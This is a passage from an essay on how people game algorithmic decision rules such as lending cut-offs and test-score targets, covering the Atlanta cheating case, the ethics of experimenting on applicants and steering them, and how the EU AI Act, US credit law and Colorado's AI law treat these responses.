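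People disputed who was to blame for cheating in Atlanta's public schools. The district set yearly targets for test scores, and teachers' and principals' evaluations depended on meeting them. In 2011 special investigators for the governor of Georgia reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, some of whom had corrected pupils' answer sheets. The investigators also blamed the district's leaders for targets that were often unrealistic and for a culture of fear. A jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering in 2015. The superintendent, who denied wrongdoing, died before she could stand trial.

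Both findings can be true. The educators knew that they were falsifying results, and the children whose inflated scores hid their need for help had done nothing wrong. But people who set a target, attach jobs to it and make honest success unlikely can foresee that some of their staff will cheat. Pressure from an employer was the central issue in Atlanta, but Bambauer and Zarsky leave gaming under such pressure out of their analysis because it raises difficult questions of its own.

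### What the institution can say for itself

Accurate decisions benefit other people as well as the institution. Other borrowers pay for bad loans through higher interest rates, and a cheat who gets a college place may take it from someone qualified. Bambauer and Zarsky note that enough gaming can make a system's decisions arbitrary, which is unfair to everyone. An institution may therefore ask qualified people to accept some burden. But this argument only supports a defence in proportion to the amount of gaming, and a lender who has never measured gaming doesn't know how much defence is justified.

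Institutions can also say that every model simplifies, and Lin and Zrnic call the misspecification of behavioural models unavoidable. In one of their examples, all but a share p of the population behaves as the model assumes, and the misspecification is then at most p. This guarantee covers the population as a whole, so even if p is only 5%, that 5% might all be single parents who have no time to work on their scores. Pointing out that every model simplifies is a fair response to the complaint that a model was wrong, but it doesn't address the complaint that the model was wrong about the same people every time.

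The designer and the institution should share responsibility according to what each knows and controls. The designer knows that the rule contains an assumption about a 20-point climb. The institution decides whether to use the rule and how to weigh a bad loan against a wrongful refusal, and it hears from the people it refuses. A designer who doesn't disclose the assumption takes on more responsibility, as does an institution that never asks about it or never reports what happened.

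In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling suggests that a designer may be liable even when somebody else uses the product. It didn't establish that Workday had discriminated, and the case isn't about whether the software's designers misjudged how people would respond to it.

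### Experimenting on applicants

If designers have a duty to find out how people respond, they have to experiment on somebody. In the estimation procedure in Xie and colleagues, for example, the institution first accepts everyone, to learn how unqualified people score. Next it audits everyone, so that nobody can cheat, and counts how many become qualified. Then it tries several arbitrary cut-offs.

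Each stage harms different people. A lender who accepts everyone makes loans that some people can't repay, and a college that does the same admits some students who will fail. Auditing everyone subjects honest applicants to inspection. In the last stage, an institution may turn away qualified people because of a cut-off it chose for research.

Lin and Zrnic also have the institution use randomly chosen rules, spread widely enough to show how responses vary. Suppose the lender picks a random cut-off between 0 and 100 for each batch of applicants, who know the cut-off and will raise their scores by up to 20 points to reach it. On average, it makes 30 bad loans and refuses 2 qualified people per 100 applicants. If it picks only cut-offs between 60 and 80, it makes 10 bad loans and refuses nobody who is qualified. The lender learns less from the narrower trial, but most of what it misses is about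 rules it would never use.

One objection to this is that people who need a loan haven't agreed to be research subjects. Asking them first only partly helps, because someone who urgently needs money may not feel free to say no, and people who know about a trial may behave differently in it. The Kenyan experiment avoided the worst of the problem because nobody could lose a loan by taking part.

However, a lender that adopts an untested rule is also experimenting on people, all of them at once and without recording what it would need to learn from the result. A small trial seems better if it could spare later applicants a wrongful refusal and the lender bears most of the risk. The lender can try cut-offs below its present one before any above it, and reconsider everyone a trial rule refused. It can also write off the debts of people who default on loans they would not normally have got. But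 it would have to keep the write-offs secret until the trial was over, or borrowers would have less reason to repay, and that secrecy is hard to reconcile with asking for informed consent.

### Steering people towards improvement

Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, which fits a rule to people as they are, from steering, which changes people so that the rule works better. Their example is a video platform that rewards creators for consistency because this makes audiences easier to predict, even if the videos get no better.

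Steering can be good for people, as when the income cut-off of 60 led applicants to become able to repay. But making people more predictable doesn't necessarily make them better off. A lender could also make its borrowers more predictable by favouring those with a steady salary, and so discourage people from starting businesses that would have done well.

Even when an institution aims for real improvement, the people it steers carry the risk. In the earlier example of studying and cheating, raising the detection rate from 20% to 50% moved about 17 of every 100 unqualified students from cheating to studying. With a 30% chance of success, about 5 of them become qualified and 12 study without success. The objective in Xie and colleagues includes what the institution gains and loses from these students, but not the students' own effort. In one variant they describe, the "improvement-encouraging"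 decision-maker counts the benefit of the successes and ignores the loss from the failures.

A college that wants more students to study should therefore care about their chance of success at least as much as about its cut-off, even if that means paying for better teaching. This doesn't justify letting students cheat.

Any rule that people respond to steers them, but the designer can say openly what it steers them towards and ask them whether they want that. Bambauer and Zarsky see some value in gaming as an exercise of autonomy, because it gives people some control over the measure others use to judge them. A person who declines to change in the way the designer thinks is better exercises the same kind of control. How much weight that control deserves again depends on whether the person can go elsewhere.

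### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, roughly its designer, and its deployer, the institution that uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing creditworthiness, selecting students or job applicants, and deciding on public benefits. A cut-off that a loan officer picks by hand may not count as an AI system, even though people respond to it in the same way.

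Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but does not explicitly require providers to examine how people will change their features to suit a rule. A careful provider would examine this anyway, especially if a defence against gaming might shut out more qualified people from one ethnic group than from another, since discrimination violates fundamental rights. Wrongful refusals that fall evenly across groups are harder to fit under the article.

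Article 15 deals with feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release and whose biased outputs may influence later inputs. This covers a college that retrains its model on labels the model produced, but not a fixed cut-off of 80, however many people respond to it. The article also requires protection against outsiders who try to manipulate a system, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it doesn't require a check that this protection isn't excessive.

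Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services and institutions that use credit-scoring systems must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first deploy it. They must identify which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harm it might do them. A lender would have to make this assessment, but most private employers would not. Here too, a good assessment would cover how people respond to the system, but the article doesn't explicitly require this.

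None of these three duties binds a lender yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

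Under the Act, a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. If the rest don't mention how people respond to a system, a provider could follow them all without examining those responses, and its system would still be presumed to comply.

Monitoring after release may matter more. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, providers of high-risk systems must still have a monitoring system and plan, but the European Commission will now issue guidance with a template, due by 2 September 2027, instead of a binding template. The Commission could use that guidance to ask providers to compare people's features before and after launch, which would reveal a wrong response model much sooner than counting defaults would.

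As adopted in 2024, the Act also allows providers to test Annex III systems in real conditions before release if, among other requirements, an authority approves the plan, the subjects give informed consent and the provider can reverse the system's decisions. These requirements could apply to a pilot of the lender's new rule, and they are close to the ethical standards for such experiments.

### What American law requires

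In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit the right to know the specific principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But according to the official commentary, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "too many recent accounts" without saying how many would be acceptable.

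The duty to give reasons therefore affects how applicants respond, but it does not require anyone to examine those responses. A refused applicant learns which facts to work on, but not how much to change them or whether the effort will be enough. Bambauer and Zarsky observed in 2018 that transparency rules of this kind make gaming easier and countermeasures harder, and that lawmakers had seldom considered either effect. The reasons a lender must give still concern its decision, not what the applicant will do next.

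Colorado tried a broader approach in its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to carry out impact assessments and give people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. Colorado postponed the law in 2025 to give legislators time to revise it, so the original text shows what they intended rather than what applies now.

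That text came closer than the credit rules to requiring forecasts of harm, but the harm it named was discrimination. If a legally protected group needed twice as much effort to gain each point, a developer who ignored the difference might have failed to take reasonable care. The duty of care would probably not have covered the people wrongly refused if the lender's cut-off of 80 turned away 10 qualified people per 100 in every group.
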